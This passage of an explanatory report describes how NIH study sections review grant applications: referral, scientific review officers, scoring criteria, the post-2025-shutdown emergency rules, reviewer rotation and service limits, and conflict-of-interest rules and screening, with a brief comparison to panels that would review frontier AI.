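# NIH study sections: rotating reviewers, conflicts of interest in small fields, and whether AI review could be staffed the same way

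## What an NIH study section does

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the US government's main funder of biomedical research. It has 27 institutes and centers, most of them devoted to a disease, an organ or a field of science. In fiscal year 2024 it gave out $37.4 billion in grants and contracts, 79% of its budget, according to 27unihted's *Peer Review at the National Institutes of Health (NIH)*, an explainer from a group outside the agency. NIH relies on study sections to judge the applications for this money. These are panels of scientists, mostly from outside the government, who read a batch of applications, discuss the strongest in a closed meeting and score them. Federal regulations call them "peer review groups" or "scientific review groups".

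Every NIH grant application has to pass two levels of review, which NIH calls the "dual review system" in *2.4 The Peer Review Process*. The study section first judges scientific and technical merit. An advisory council attached to the institute that would pay for the work then considers whether it suits the institute's mission. NIH can fund only applications that both levels have approved, according to *Information for Reviewers*.

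The reviewers come from the same community as the applicants. In slides from October 2020, Le Bonheur, a children's hospital in Memphis, described study section members as a mix of senior and junior scientists who usually hold NIH funding themselves. A Department of Health and Human Services regulation limits federal employees to a quarter of the seats on each panel.

### Receipt and referral

In February 2023 NIH held a mock study section to show applicants what happens in these closed meetings. The first application came from a fictional early-career researcher, Jane Johnson, who wanted to test the hormone insulin-like growth factor 1 as a treatment for opioid addiction.

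A real application of this kind goes first to the Division of Receipt and Referral, an office of the Center for Scientific Review (CSR), the NIH unit that runs study sections. Staff there check that it follows the formatting and submission rules and assign it to an institute that might fund it (in Johnson's case, the National Institute on Drug Abuse) and to a study section whose subject fits. Johnson may use an optional form to request a particular institute or study section and to list the kinds of expertise her reviewers will need, but she may not suggest names. Brian Hoshaw, then acting review policy officer at NIH, told applicants in 2023 that staff ignore any names on the form because they cannot tell whether the applicant has a relationship with the person.

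The Center for Scientific Review (CSR) has managed the first level of review for all of NIH since mid-2025. Before then, 23 institutes and centers also ran their own panels. *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review* (Jacobson, 2026), a slide deck by CSR's acting director, reports that CSR reviewed 66,697 applications in 2024 and took on about 30,000 more a year with the change. The same slides give CSR's earlier share of reviews as 77%, which would put the number transferred closer to 20,000. Growth in submissions may account for the difference. Jacobson's predecessor expected nearly 100,000 applications in fiscal year 2026.

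### The scientific review officer and the panel

Each study section has a scientific review officer (SRO), an NIH employee who usually trained as a researcher. NIH's Center for Scientific Review had 465 SROs in May 2026. The SRO recruits the reviewers, screens them for conflicts of interest, decides who reads which application, makes sure the meeting follows the law and writes up the result. Under NIH's grants policy, the SRO is also the applicant's point of contact until the meeting ends. SROs do not score applications, but they can have a good deal of influence by choosing the few people who will read each one closely.

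A standing study section has a roster of members who generally serve four-year terms and typically meet three times a year. NIH appoints them before it knows who will apply. When a batch of applications calls for knowledge the members lack, the scientific review officer (SRO) invites temporary reviewers for that one meeting. Most applications for the R01, NIH's standard research project grant, go to standing study sections.

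A special emphasis panel has no fixed-term members, and the SRO recruits everyone after the applications have arrived. NIH uses these panels for special topics and small business grants. It also uses them for applications from a standing study section's own members, because HHS presumes that people who meet regularly cannot be objective about one another's work. Recruiting late helps in a narrow field because the SRO already knows who the applicants are and can look for experts with no tie to them. It also gives the SRO more discretion than a fixed roster would.

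Centralization has increased the use of special emphasis panels, at least for now. Jacobson reports that the transferred applications far exceed what the existing study sections can absorb, and that many study sections run at least one overflow panel every round. CSR plans 52 new standing study sections to handle the excess. It has also set up 66 recurring special emphasis panels for training awards, career awards, and large multi-part projects.

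The 567 meetings that CSR rescheduled in November 2025 involved 18,900 reviewers and more than 30,000 applications, or about 33 reviewers and 53 applications per meeting across all types of panel. NIH pays each reviewer an honorarium of $200 per meeting day. That does not cover preparation, which takes dozens of hours according to 27unihted, so reviewers largely donate their time.

### Critiques and the three factors

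The scientific review officer (SRO) assigns each application to at least three reviewers. A clinical trial or another complicated project may get five to seven. Before the meeting, each assigned reviewer writes a critique and enters a preliminary "overall impact" score from 1 (best) to 9. For a research project, overall impact means the likelihood that the work will exert a "sustained, powerful influence" on its field.

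Reviewers also score the parts of the application. They used to rate five criteria from 1 to 9: significance, investigator, innovation, approach and environment. For research project grants that reached advisory councils from the autumn of 2025 onwards, NIH has grouped the five into three factors:

- **Importance of the research** combines significance and innovation. Reviewers score it from 1 to 9.
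- **Rigor and feasibility** covers the approach. Reviewers score it from 1 to 9.
- **Expertise and resources** covers the investigator and the environment. Reviewers choose between two ratings.

Reviewers decide for themselves how to weigh these factors in the overall impact score rather than averaging them, and one fatal flaw can determine the result. NIH has now given its first instruction about weights, which is that the score for importance sets the limit on how good the overall score can be.

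The two-way rating was meant partly to curb the influence of reputation. NIH had long worried that reviewers gave famous researchers and rich institutions the benefit of the doubt, which put applicants they did not know at a disadvantage. When reviewers rate only whether a team can do the work, they have little room to score a more prestigious team higher.

It is hard to tell from the evidence so far whether this has worked. Jacobson compares about 10,600 applications from the last round under the old criteria with about 10,500 from the first round under the new ones, using a regression to estimate how strongly each part drove the overall score. Each standardized weight is the change in the overall score, in standard deviations, that goes with a change of one standard deviation in that part. Before the change, the weights were 0.65 for approach, 0.25 for significance and 0.09 for innovation.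 Afterwards, they were 0.56 for rigor and feasibility and 0.46 for importance. This is a real shift towards judging whether the work is worth doing, though some of it must reflect reviewers following the new instruction.

We can learn much less about reputation from these numbers. The investigator and environment scores already had tiny weights under the old system, 0.05 and 0.01, and the factor that replaced them has a weight of 0.02. But a reviewer who admires an applicant may read a vague experimental plan charitably and give it a better approach score, and this analysis cannot separate out that effect. A rating with only two values will also tend to have a small standardized weight if nearly every team receives the better one. And the regression covers only the scores that reviewers entered before the meeting, so it cannot show how reputation affects them once discussion begins.

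### The meeting and the vote

The panel normally discusses only the half of its applications with the better preliminary scores. The rest receive written critiques but no overall impact score.

At the mock meeting, the SRO, Latarsha Carithers, began with the rules on confidentiality and conflicts. One panel member had a conflict with Johnson's application and moved to a video waiting room until the discussion ended. The chair, a panel member rather than an NIH employee, then asked the three assigned reviewers for their preliminary scores, which were two, three and five.

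The first reviewer praised the idea and the rigor of the plan. The second, a pharmacologist, was satisfied that the team had the right skills. The third, a behavioral neuroscientist, disliked the controls in the animal experiments but said she would adjust her score because those experiments were only one part of the project. The chair then opened the discussion to everyone, and a chemist who was not one of the three asked whether anyone on the team had worked with this growth factor, which can be tricky.

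The program officer from the funding institute offered to answer, since he had been advising Johnson, but Carithers stopped him. Program staff may observe a meeting and, with the SRO's permission, answer general questions about the funding call, but they must not join the discussion of any individual application. Otherwise, people who help decide on funding would influence the merit judgement they later receive. One of the assigned reviewers answered instead that a co-investigator had the experience.

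After the chair's summary, the three reviewers gave final scores of two, two and three. Those scores set the range for everyone else, and all members without a conflict of interest then scored privately. Earlier, a member had asked what score would get an application funded. Carithers declined to say, explaining that panels assess merit and do not discuss funding.

NIH wrote this scene as a lesson, so it shows how a meeting should run and isn't evidence of how panels behave. It does show why panels need discussion. When a project spans several disciplines, each assigned reviewer may be competent to judge only some of the aims, and the panel has to combine their partial judgements. The scene also shows how much influence the three assigned reviewers have. They set the range of scores within which the other members vote, and a skeptic among them can widen it. Many of the other members will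 not have studied the application closely.

### From score to award

NIH averages the votes and multiplies by ten, so a mean of 2.4 becomes a 24 on a scale from 10 to 90. Most R01 applications also receive a percentile, which corrects for some panels scoring more harshly than others. The applicant normally sees the score within three business days. The summary statement follows some weeks later and contains the critiques, the scores for the separate parts and, if the panel discussed the application, an account of the discussion.

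After the SRO's part ends, program staff at the institute weigh the score, percentile and summary statement against the institute's priorities and draw up a proposed funding plan. The advisory council, made up of scientists and members of the public, does not review the science again. The National Institute of Mental Health's *Peer Review Process* explains that the council concurs with the study section's recommendation or declines to, and may add advice about priorities. By law, the institute's director makes the final decision. People disagree about how much the director should rely on the score, and NIH proposed in *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) to stop releasing it even to its own program staff.

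### The temporary rules since the 2025 shutdown

Since November 2025, panels have discussed fewer applications than this. A lapse in federal funding closed much of the government for 43 days from October 1, 2025, at the height of NIH's autumn review round. The shutdown left more than 32,000 applications waiting and led CSR to cancel over 500 meetings. To catch up, NIH adopted emergency rules, which CSR's then acting director described in Reed (2025), *Emergency Modifications to NIH Peer Review*.

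Under these rules, the members vote the applications into three groups. They discuss the top 30 to 35%. They label the middle third "competitive but not discussed", and institutes may still fund those applications. They label the lowest third "not competitive and not discussed", and it drops out of consideration. Every application still receives three written critiques. For discussed applications, a sentence on the degree of consensus and a few bullet points replace the narrative account of the discussion.

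Reed expected the rules to last through the May 2026 round of advisory councils. NIH later extended them to the October 2026 round. *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), issued on September 8, extended them again to the January 2027 round, which covers applications that study sections would ordinarily review in the autumn of 2026. In May, Jacobson still thought NIH was on track for a normal autumn, but by September the main problem had shifted from the shutdown backlog to the volume of new applications. NIH had more than 35,000 applications under review for a single round, excluding small business grants, compared with a previous record of 33,640.

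Reed assured applicants that the rules would not affect their chances. *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a post by a scientist who served on a study section under the rules, gives some reason to doubt that being "considered for funding" helps the middle third much. Overall success rates fell from about 20% to about 13% in fiscal year 2025, largely because NIH began paying for several years of a grant up front. The percentile within which virtually every application got funded dropped from roughly the 9th to the 4th. Very little money can be left for applications that a panel did not discuss. CSR intends to evaluate the rules, but Jacobson's slides don't include the number of middle-third applications that won a grant.

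For an application in that group, three readers now mostly determine how its merit is judged. The panel still votes on where to place it, but without a discussion, in which a fourth member might catch a mistake or notice that one of the three was unusually generous or harsh. In a large field, the SRO can usually find three readers who know the subject and have no stake in the result. In a small one, the people who understand the work best may have trained the applicant, published with her or competed with her to reach the same result, and the application shows them her unpublished plans. The problem would be at least as serious for rotating academic panels that reviewed frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which a small number of companies build and guard closely. In both cases, the question is whether a panel can be expert, impartial and discreet when there are few experts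 to choose from.

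## How members are chosen and rotated

A study section's scientific review officer (SRO) starts the search for new members. The Center for Scientific Review's *Selection Criteria* lists the sources SROs use: recent papers, scientific meetings, successful grant applicants, and suggestions from NIH program staff, advisory councils and scientific societies. SROs may also ask current and former members, taking care not to give one subset of the field too many seats. Scientists who want to serve can also send in a CV.

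In a narrow field, most of these routes may lead to the same few dozen people, since the people who publish the papers also win the grants and fill the panels. CSR tried to widen the search in August 2020 with a tool called Reviewer Finder. It gives SROs one place to search recommendations, a database of early-career scientists and a list of grant holders who have seldom served. *CSR Advisory Council Update* (Byrnes, 2020), a presentation by CSR's director at the time, described the tool as part of a move away from recruiting by "mental rolodex".

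### From trial service to the director's signature

Candidates have to be active scientists and recognized authorities in their field. The SRO checks their funding, publications and earlier review work. Members may not also sit on an institute's advisory council, which keeps the two levels of review separate. The SRO also has to balance the panel by specialty, seniority and geography. Until early 2025 the criteria also asked for diversity of gender, race and ethnicity, according to 27unihted's *The Quiet Attack On Science*, a campaigning essay by anonymous current and former NIH staff.

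Most candidates first serve as temporary reviewers. This gives the SRO a chance to see how they argue, whether they listen and whether they treat applications fairly, none of which shows on a CV. Once a year the SRO then puts together a nomination package. It contains a letter on the panel's needs, a slate of names with proposed terms, and evidence for each nominee, including support from independent sources. The package goes in turn to:

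1. the chief of the SRO's review branch
2. the director of the division above that branch
3. CSR's committee management office
4. program staff at the relevant institutes, who comment on it
5. the director of CSR
6. NIH's central committee management office
7. the director of NIH, who signs it.

A rejection at any stage sends the package back to the SRO for revision. NIH's leadership signs last, so it can also veto nominees.

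CSR also asks outside scientists about the nominees, and it sometimes drops a nominee after an objection. Byrnes (2024) described examples in *CSR Update*. One scientist wrote that a nominee was closed to ideas that contradicted his own "dogma", and CSR dropped the nominee after talking to the scientist and discussing the matter among staff. In another case, the objection was about a nominee's expertise, and CSR staff consulted a standing member and watched the nominee at a review meeting before removing the nominee from the slate.

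These cases suggest that vetting sometimes changes a slate, although Byrnes did not report how often. In a small field, the people best placed to judge a nominee may be the nominee's scientific opponents, so a complaint about "entrenched views" may describe a bad reviewer accurately or may only reflect a rival's disagreement. CSR can compare several opinions, as it did in a third case where comments from inside and outside NIH agreed, but this works less well if everyone it can ask is on the same side of a dispute.

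Only standing members go through the whole chain. Temporary reviewers often make up a significant part of the panel at a given meeting, and the SRO's own judgement matters much more in choosing them.

### Four years on, one year off

A panel's standing members serve overlapping four-year terms, so a quarter of them leave each year. A former member may serve a second term after at least one year away.

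These rules guarantee turnover but not new people. For example, an SRO could fill a 20-seat panel indefinitely from the same 25 people, divided into five groups of five. Each year, four groups would serve and one would sit out. Group A would sit out the first year, group B the second, and so on, with the cycle restarting after five years. Members would serve four-year terms with one year off between them, and a quarter of the panel would change each year.

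The smallest possible circle is the number of seats multiplied by (term + absence) / term, which here gives 20 × 5/4 = 25. If former members had to stay away for four years, the minimum would be 40. If they could never return, the panel would need the original 20 people plus five new members in each of the next 11 years, for a total of 75 over 12 years.

CSR has published nothing to suggest that any panel works like this. Under its criteria, SROs are supposed to keep panels from becoming static, and seven sets of readers would have to accept the repetition. But preventing it depends on their judgement, because the term limit would allow it. The temptation to go back to the same people is also greatest where few others know the subject.

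### Limits on repeated service

The term limit also doesn't stop people from serving repeatedly as temporary reviewers. CSR tracks this by counting the meetings each reviewer has attended over 12 years, or 36 review rounds. In figures Jacobson presented in 2026, 95.8% of reviewers had attended 1 to 36 meetings, 3.7% had attended 37 to 72, and 0.5% had attended 73 or more.

Reviewers in the top group have averaged more than two meetings per round for 12 years. A seat on one standing panel accounts for only one meeting a round, so these reviewers must have accepted many other invitations. Seger (2024), in *Advisory Council Updated on Strategies to Enhance NIH Peer Review*, calls them "super-reviewers". Most reviewers attend between one and five meetings over those 12 years.

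The count would miss the alternating circle described above, because each of those 25 people would attend 27 to 30 meetings in 12 years, which puts them all in the lowest group. The count identifies individuals who review unusually often, but a panel can depend on a small circle even if nobody in it does.

NIH itself had encouraged some of the heavy service. From 2009, as a reward, it let anyone who served six or more times in 18 months submit their own grant applications outside the usual deadlines, a privilege called continuous submission. In January 2020 NIH announced that it would end this privilege for frequent temporary reviewers but keep it for standing members. In the announcement, which appears in *NIH continuous submission for frequent ad hoc reviewers is quietly dropped* (2021), a blog post by a scientist who had reviewed often for NIH, the agency said the old policy had the unintended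 effect of "encouraging excessive review service and thus disproportionate influence by some". NIH described the change as one step towards "limiting over-utilization of the same reviewers".

That passage withdraws an incentive but sets no maximum number of meetings, so on its own it would leave an SRO free to keep inviting the same person. Jacobson also credits new guidance, training and a change of culture among staff, and he describes excessively high service as "almost eliminated".

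The published counts show a more modest fall. *CSR reviews its reviewers — and makes changes*, an article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, reproduces CSR's January 2020 count of 24,642 people who had reviewed in the previous two years. Of these, 94% had attended 1 to 36 meetings and 5% had attended 37 to 72, which leaves about 1% who had attended more. The top group has therefore roughly halved. Recent behavior may have changed more, because the count covers 12 years and still includes meetings from before the policy.

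The blog post's author was not persuaded that frequent reviewers had too much influence. The author pointed out that SROs decide whom to invite and that reviewers do not volunteer for particular panels. The author also could not remember ever serving with the same person twice. This is one person's experience, but if a few people do review too often, SROs are responsible because they keep inviting them.

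Jacobson adds a more serious concern, that people guilty of tampering with review were disproportionately common among those with very high service. He does not say how many there were, and the association has more than one possible explanation. Suppose every meeting carries the same small risk that a given reviewer will tamper. Someone who attends 80 meetings is then much more likely to tamper at some point than someone who attends four. But if 20 people attended four meetings each instead, the expected number of offences would be the same. Limits on service reduce tampering only if the risk per meeting rises with repeated service, perhaps because regulars build relationships in which they can trade favors, or if people who intend to cheat accept more invitations. Both are plausible, but we cannot tell from Jacobson's statement whether either is true.

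### Fewer full professors

CSR has also changed the seniority of its panels. Its guidance used to say that full professors should make up at least half of each panel. Many SROs treated this minimum as an instruction to prefer full professors, which kept some midcareer and junior scientists off panels. CSR dropped the requirement around the start of 2020. The table uses data from Byrnes and Jacobson to show the academic rank of appointed members, leaving out a small group with other titles.

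| Year | Appointed members | Full professors | Associate professors | Assistant professors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3,351 | 73.5% | 20.7% | 0.5% |
| 2020 | 3,386 | 68.4% | 25.1% | 1.2% |
| 2021 | 3,343 | 60.6% | 31.5% | 2.8% |
| 2022 | 3,437 | 52.4% | 38.4% | 4.8% |
| 2023 | 3,521 | 45.0% | 43.6% | 7.6% |
| 2024 | 3,520 | 45.5% | 43.8% | 7.7% |

Full professor membership is now below the old minimum. Associate professors took most of the seats that full professors gave up, and this shift had largely stopped by 2023. The number of assistant professors rose from about 17 to about 270.

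The Early Career Reviewer program brings in junior scientists as temporary reviewers. According to a 2019 working group report from the Center for Scientific Review (CSR), the program aims to teach new investigators how review works, so that they write better applications, and to build a larger and more varied pool of trained reviewers. Participants needed an independent research program and at least two years in a faculty or similar post. Postdoctoral fellows could not take part. After a revision in late 2019, CSR told scientific review officers to include two early-career reviewers on each standing panel and one or two on larger special emphasis panels. CSR recruited 940 early-career reviewers in 2020, up from 575 the year before.

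These junior reviewers used to have a light workload and extra help from the SRO. According to 27unihted, CSR stopped requiring SROs to include them during the emergency measures after the 2025 shutdown, then restored the requirement for the October 2026 council round without the reduced workload. The group concedes that a heavier load may lead junior reviewers to speak up more, but it expects fewer to volunteer because they are trying to win their first grants and earn tenure.

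### What rotation costs

Rotation regularly removes members who have learned how to do the job. On a 20-seat panel with staggered terms, five members are always in their first year. A scientist who revises a rejected application may find that a reviewer who understood the first version has left. Temporary reviewers make this worse, since they may attend one meeting and never see the panel's later work. Written critiques preserve some of what reviewers knew, but much of the discussion is never written down.

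The Center for Scientific Review warns that yearly departures could "dramatically affect the breadth" of a panel's expertise unless the scientific review officer (SRO) plans well ahead. If only one member understands a method, her replacement has to understand it too, and the SRO may need to try out the replacement before the departing member's term ends.

CSR has 3,520 appointed members on four-year terms, so it has to fill about 880 seats a year to keep its membership at that size. The 52 new study sections it plans would need roughly 1,000 more members at 20 seats each, and CSR would have to stagger their first terms to avoid losing whole panels at once. Including temporary reviewers, CSR's SROs recruited more than 19,000 reviewers in fiscal year 2024.

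The incentives have since weakened. NIH (2026) announced the end of continuous submission for standing members too, because applications arrived up to nine weeks after the deadline and held up review. Reviewers can now submit up to two weeks late if they take part in a meeting within four weeks of the deadline. A temporary reviewer gets that allowance for taking part in a single meeting, so the allowance gives nobody a reason to accept a four-year term, as 27unihted points out.

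CSR has argued that there are plenty of people left to ask. On January 1, 2020, 22,608 people held active R01 grants, and 18% of them, about 4,000 people, had not served in the previous 12 years, according to Harvard Medical School's *Noni Byrnes Director, NIH Center for Scientific Review*. But some of them may have already refused, and a national surplus is little help to an SRO who needs someone experienced in an unusual technique.

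### The dispute over junior panels

Some scientists think panels have become worse. Under the heading "anecdata", Byrnes collected their complaints about "more rookie mistakes", "too many assistant professors" and the disappearance of senior scientists. One commenter on a nomination slate was "fundamentally opposed" to giving young faculty regular seats, saying they generally lack the necessary breadth. An NIH institute was concerned that membership could damage the careers of two very junior nominees, and suggested that they serve only occasionally until they were less vulnerable.

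CSR replied that assistant professors hold fewer than a tenth of the seats and that rank is a poor guide to competence. Two nominees whom a critic considered too inexperienced had each been assistant professors for five years, one with two active R01 grants and the other with one. Byrnes also argued that a wider pool makes it harder for one school of thought to dominate a panel and shut out new ideas. She said CSR would act on specific evidence of bias or missing expertise, but not on general unease about junior faculty.

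This answers the claim that senior scientists have disappeared, and it is a good defense of those nominees, but it does not settle whether reviews have become worse. The figures record academic rank, not reviewing experience, and a full professor can make rookie mistakes at a first meeting. Byrnes estimated that complaints to CSR amounted to between 0.01% and 0.1% of about 67,000 applications in a year. But CSR did not track complaints before 2020, so it cannot compare this rate with that of the older panels, and many disappointed applicants will revise and try again instead of complaining. Byrnes acknowledged that nobody has a validated measure of how well peer review picks out good science, so neither the critics nor CSR can show whether the newer panels choose better or worse than the ones they replaced.

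## How conflicts of interest are screened

Many study section members eventually face an application from a collaborator, a former student or someone at their own university. NIH lists the ties that disqualify a reviewer and requires reviewers to declare them. The scientific review officer (SRO) can also exclude a reviewer who sees no conflict. The legal basis is 42 CFR Part 52h, the Department of Health and Human Services regulation on scientific peer review, which distinguishes real conflicts of interest from apparent ones.

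### Real and apparent conflicts

A reviewer has a real conflict when a financial or other interest in the application is likely to bias the evaluation. The interest may belong to the reviewer, a close relative or a professional associate, meaning a colleague, mentor or student with whom the reviewer works now or has worked within the past three years. Under the definitions in the Federal Register (2004), a real conflict is established when the regulation prescribes it, the reviewer acknowledges it, or the scientific review officer (SRO) decides that it exists.

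An apparent conflict is an interest that would make a reasonable person question a reviewer's impartiality, even if the SRO thinks it unlikely to bias her. Suppose the applicant's university paid a reviewer $3,000 for a lecture. That is too little to create a real conflict automatically, and the SRO may be sure the reviewer would be fair. But if a reasonable person would still doubt it, the reviewer can't take part in reviewing the application.

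Real and apparent conflicts both lead to recusal. The distinction matters mainly because NIH can waive an apparent conflict more easily than a real one. One commenter on the draft regulation called the distinction artificial and proposed a single test of whether some personal advantage made a biased review a realistic probability. NIH kept both definitions. The commenter's test is simpler, but it would admit a reviewer whom outsiders had good reason to distrust if the SRO trusted her.

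### Why outside reviewers are not government employees

Outside experts who advise the US government often become special government employees, which makes them subject to the conflict-of-interest laws for federal staff. Members of NIH's advisory councils have this status, but study section members do not, even though they judge the same applications.

NIH gave its legal reasons in 2004, after the Office of Government Ethics asked for them. Congress lets NIH's director set up peer review groups outside the usual federal personnel laws. It also requires NIH to keep review consistent with the system that existed on November 20, 1985, when NIH paid reviewers through a mechanism for outside awards and did not appoint them as employees. These reasons rest on statute and history and do not depend on reviewers posing less risk than council members.

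The exemption makes recruitment much easier. Federal conflict law generally treats an employer's financial interests as the employee's own, which could give a professor a conflict with every application from a large university system. Under NIH's own regulation, a tie to the institution does not automatically create a conflict with all of them. Federal scientists who serve on study sections are still subject to the stricter law, but NIH said in 2004 that they made up only about 1% of reviewers.

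The 2004 rule was the first revision of the regulation since 1982. It clarified the status of reviewers and set a limit on how much money a reviewer could receive from an applicant's institution. NIH had proposed $5,000 but adopted $10,000, to match another federal rule and so that scientists could accept ordinary fees for seminars and consultations without reporting each one. The regulation lets NIH adjust the limit for inflation, but NIH still uses $10,000, so the limit has become stricter in real terms.

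In response to comments, NIH also narrowed the rule about relatives and associates so that their interests count towards a real conflict only if the reviewer knows about them. Commenters had pointed out that an interest she doesn't know about can hardly bias her. The change is sensible, but it gives her no reason to ask whether her closest collaborator owns shares in a company that has applied.

### Which ties exclude a reviewer

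NIH excludes reviewers with conflicts in two ways. A reviewer who is "out of the room" may not read, discuss or score one application but judges the others as usual. A reviewer who is "out of the meeting" cannot serve on that panel. The table lists the main tests for grant applications, taken from NIH's current conflict page.

| Reviewer's tie to the application | Limit | Reviewer stays out of |
|---|---|---|
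| Has a major professional role in the project | None | The meeting |
| Would gain a direct financial benefit | Any amount | The meeting |
| Sits on an NIH advisory council | None | The meeting |
| Works at the same institution as the lead investigator or another major participant | Current job, including secondary appointments | The room |
| Is interviewing for a job at such an institution | Current or recent | The room |
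| Has an indirect financial interest | Above $10,000 a year | The room |
| Has collaborated, published or applied for a grant with a major participant | Past 3 years | The room |
| Has been a major participant's trainee or adviser | Past 10 years | The room |
| Wrote a letter of support or reference | This application | The room |
| Sits on the project's advisory board | Current | The room |

Excluding a reviewer from the whole meeting makes sense when she would benefit from one of the applications. Applications compete for discussion time and a good percentile, so she could help her own by scoring the others low, even if she left the room while hers was discussed. But a reviewer whose close collaborator has applied has a weaker form of the same incentive, and NIH lets her score all the competing applications. Her single vote among about 30 would seldom move an average far, but she could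 do more harm as one of the three assigned reviewers on a competing application.

NIH is stricter about research contracts, where every conflict keeps the reviewer out of the meeting.

NIH's *Revised Policy for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Initial Peer Review* (2012) defines a direct financial benefit as $1 or more that a person would receive if NIH funded the application. It usually appears in the project's budget, for example as a consultant's fee. An indirect benefit comes from the applicant institution or the lead investigator by some other route, and the $10,000 limit applies to the total. A reviewer who earned $2,000 for speaking at an applicant company and owns $9,000 of its stock is over the limit.

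The regulation defines close relatives as parents, spouses, domestic partners and children. It leaves out siblings, whom NIH (2005) included in an information sheet for reviewers. The current page counts close family members as part of "the reviewer", which suggests that a reviewer must miss the meeting if her husband has a major role in a project. NIH's *Reviewer Guidance on Conflict of Interest Assessment*, a one-page chart, is more lenient. It keeps a reviewer out of the room if a family member is involved, and out of the meeting only if that family member would gain financially.

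**Professional ties.** The 2012 policy covers planned as well as completed collaborations, so a reviewer who is negotiating one with the applicant has to leave the room. Reviewers must also leave if they serve on the project's data and safety monitoring board or are named as a speaker in a conference grant application.

NIH has tightened several of these tests since 2012. The policy then applied the same three-year period to mentors and students as to other collaborators. The Code of Federal Regulations still does, so NIH's ten-year period is stricter than the regulation requires. The 2012 policy also referred to negotiating for employment, while the current page counts an interview. SROs used to assess secondary appointments case by case, but these are now on the list.

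NIH has relaxed the conflict-of-interest test for co-authors of very large papers. Under the 2012 policy, a reviewer who had recently co-authored a research paper with the applicant could need a waiver even if the paper had many authors. NIH's current page says that a "mega-multi-authored publication" generally creates no conflict, though it advises reviewers to check with the scientific review officer (SRO). Two people among hundreds of authors may never have met, whereas a student and her doctoral adviser may stay loyal to each other for decades. This change brings the rule closer to how well people are likely to know one another.

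### Separate campuses and minor roles

The employment test would exclude many reviewers if NIH treated every university system as one employer. HHS therefore allows NIH to treat parts of a large organization as separate if they are independent enough and the reviewer has no responsibilities that significantly affect the other part. A professor at one University of California campus can review an application from another. Harvard's affiliates also count as separate, as do the schools of engineering and of arts and sciences at Johns Hopkins. Two departments within the same school do not, so a chemist has to leave the room while the panel discusses an application from a biologist in the same school.

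Investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder that supports scientists at many universities, may also review one another if they work at different schools. None of these exceptions removes a conflict that arises from another tie. A professor who published with the applicant last year still has a conflict, even if they work on different campuses.

The other main exception is for minor roles, in which a person does not contribute to the science in a substantive, measurable way. Someone who supplies the applicant with cells that any laboratory can obtain may still review the application. A scientist who gives data to the same public repository, or who wrote a review article with the applicant but did no research with her, may also review it. The SRO decides each case individually.

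Grant applications may list "other significant contributors", who promise to help with the science but commit no set amount of time. NIH treats this as a major role, even if it is unpaid, so it excludes these contributors from the meeting.

### From self-declaration to certification

Screening starts before a reviewer joins the panel. Under the sample invitation in NIH's *Sample Emails Received by Reviewers*, a prospective reviewer logs in to an online system and certifies a confidentiality statement. The prospective reviewer then sees the applications, the institutions and people involved, and sometimes the abstracts, and marks every application that poses or may pose a conflict.

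The SRO reviews these declarations, decides how to handle each one, and can impose a recusal that the reviewer did not request. Software also helps identify conflicts. According to NIH's *Peer Review*, a page archived in 2009, the system that review staff used could automatically check for conflicts between reviewers and applications.

Once a conflict is recorded, the system blocks part of the reviewer's access to the application. According to NIH's *Accessing the List of Applications Screen*, "COI" replaces the reviewer's role on that application, and the links for submitting and reading critiques disappear. The reviewer also cannot see the preliminary scores. The instructions mention hiding the application folder only for a "CD Conflict," a term they do not explain. NIH's conflict page says that a reviewer whose conflict requires leaving the room cannot access the application at all, so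 either the SRO marks all such conflicts as "CD Conflicts" or the software allows more access than the policy does.

Before the meeting, each outside reviewer must certify that she has no real or apparent conflict with any application, or name the applications she has conflicts with and recuse herself from them. Until she signs, she cannot submit critiques or scores, or read other reviewers' critiques. If she chooses "no conflict" when the system has one on record, it displays a warning. NIH's *Pre-Meeting Conflict of Interest Certification* shows that she can then change her answer or certify anyway. The system keeps a dated history, and she must sign again if a conflict is added or removed before the meeting.

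When a reviewer finishes taking part, she signs a second certification that she was absent whenever the panel discussed an application with which she had a conflict, according to NIH's *Post Meeting Conflict of Interest Certification*. The 2005 information sheet required reviewers to certify under penalty of perjury that they had disclosed every conflict to the best of their knowledge.

The signatures make it hard for a reviewer to claim later that she did not know the rules. But they provide no new information, because the person who left a tie off the first form also signs the second. NIH needs evidence from another source to find an undeclared tie.

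### How many conflicts reviewers declare

Gallo, Lemaster and Glisson (2015), in *Frequency and Type of Conflicts of Interest in the Peer Review*, measured how many conflicts of interest reviewers fail to disclose. Their data came from the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), not NIH. AIBS is a scientific organization that runs peer review for other funders, and it employed all three researchers. Eight panels reviewed 282 biomedical applications to one funding program in a single year. The analysis covered the 94 reviewers who attended in person.

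AIBS looked for conflicts in two ways before it assigned any applications. Reviewers saw who was involved in each application and filled in a form with seven categories of conflict, including shared institutions, collaborations within two years and financial interests. Staff also searched the applications for the reviewers' names and institutions, and searched the reviewers' CVs for the names and institutions of the applicants and their collaborators. AIBS identified 66 conflicts using the two methods.

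| Type of conflict | Declared by reviewers | Found by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Shared institution | 0 | 21 |
| Collaboration | 19 | 21 |
| Other, such as personal connections | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 43 |

Staff therefore found 65% of the conflicts. The first row is the strangest result, since reviewers know where they work. They may have thought that a colleague in an unrelated department posed no risk, or that staff would notice the shared address. Reviewers declared fewer than half of the conflicts that came from collaborations, and these reasons explain those omissions less well. Gallo and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have made mistakes, misunderstood the rules, thought the risk was low or wanted to help a collaborator, but their data cannot be used to distinguish between these causes.

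None of the conflicts was financial, but AIBS had already ruled out anyone whom an application named as key personnel, a collaborator or a consultant. CVs do not normally list stock or consulting income, so the staff search could not have found a financial tie that a reviewer chose to hide. Such ties may also be rare in basic biology. On the median panel, an average of 1.4% of reviewers had a conflict with any given application. Gallo and colleagues contrast this with the 13% that Genevieve Pham-Kanter reported in 2014 for regulatory reviews, where most of the conflicts were financial and the experts often had links to industry.

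Junior scientists made up 36% of the reviewers but accounted for 55% of the conflicts, while mid-level scientists made up 30% and accounted for 8%. These figures do not support the idea that younger panels have fewer ties. But there were only 66 conflicts in all, so a few well-connected people could have produced much of the difference.

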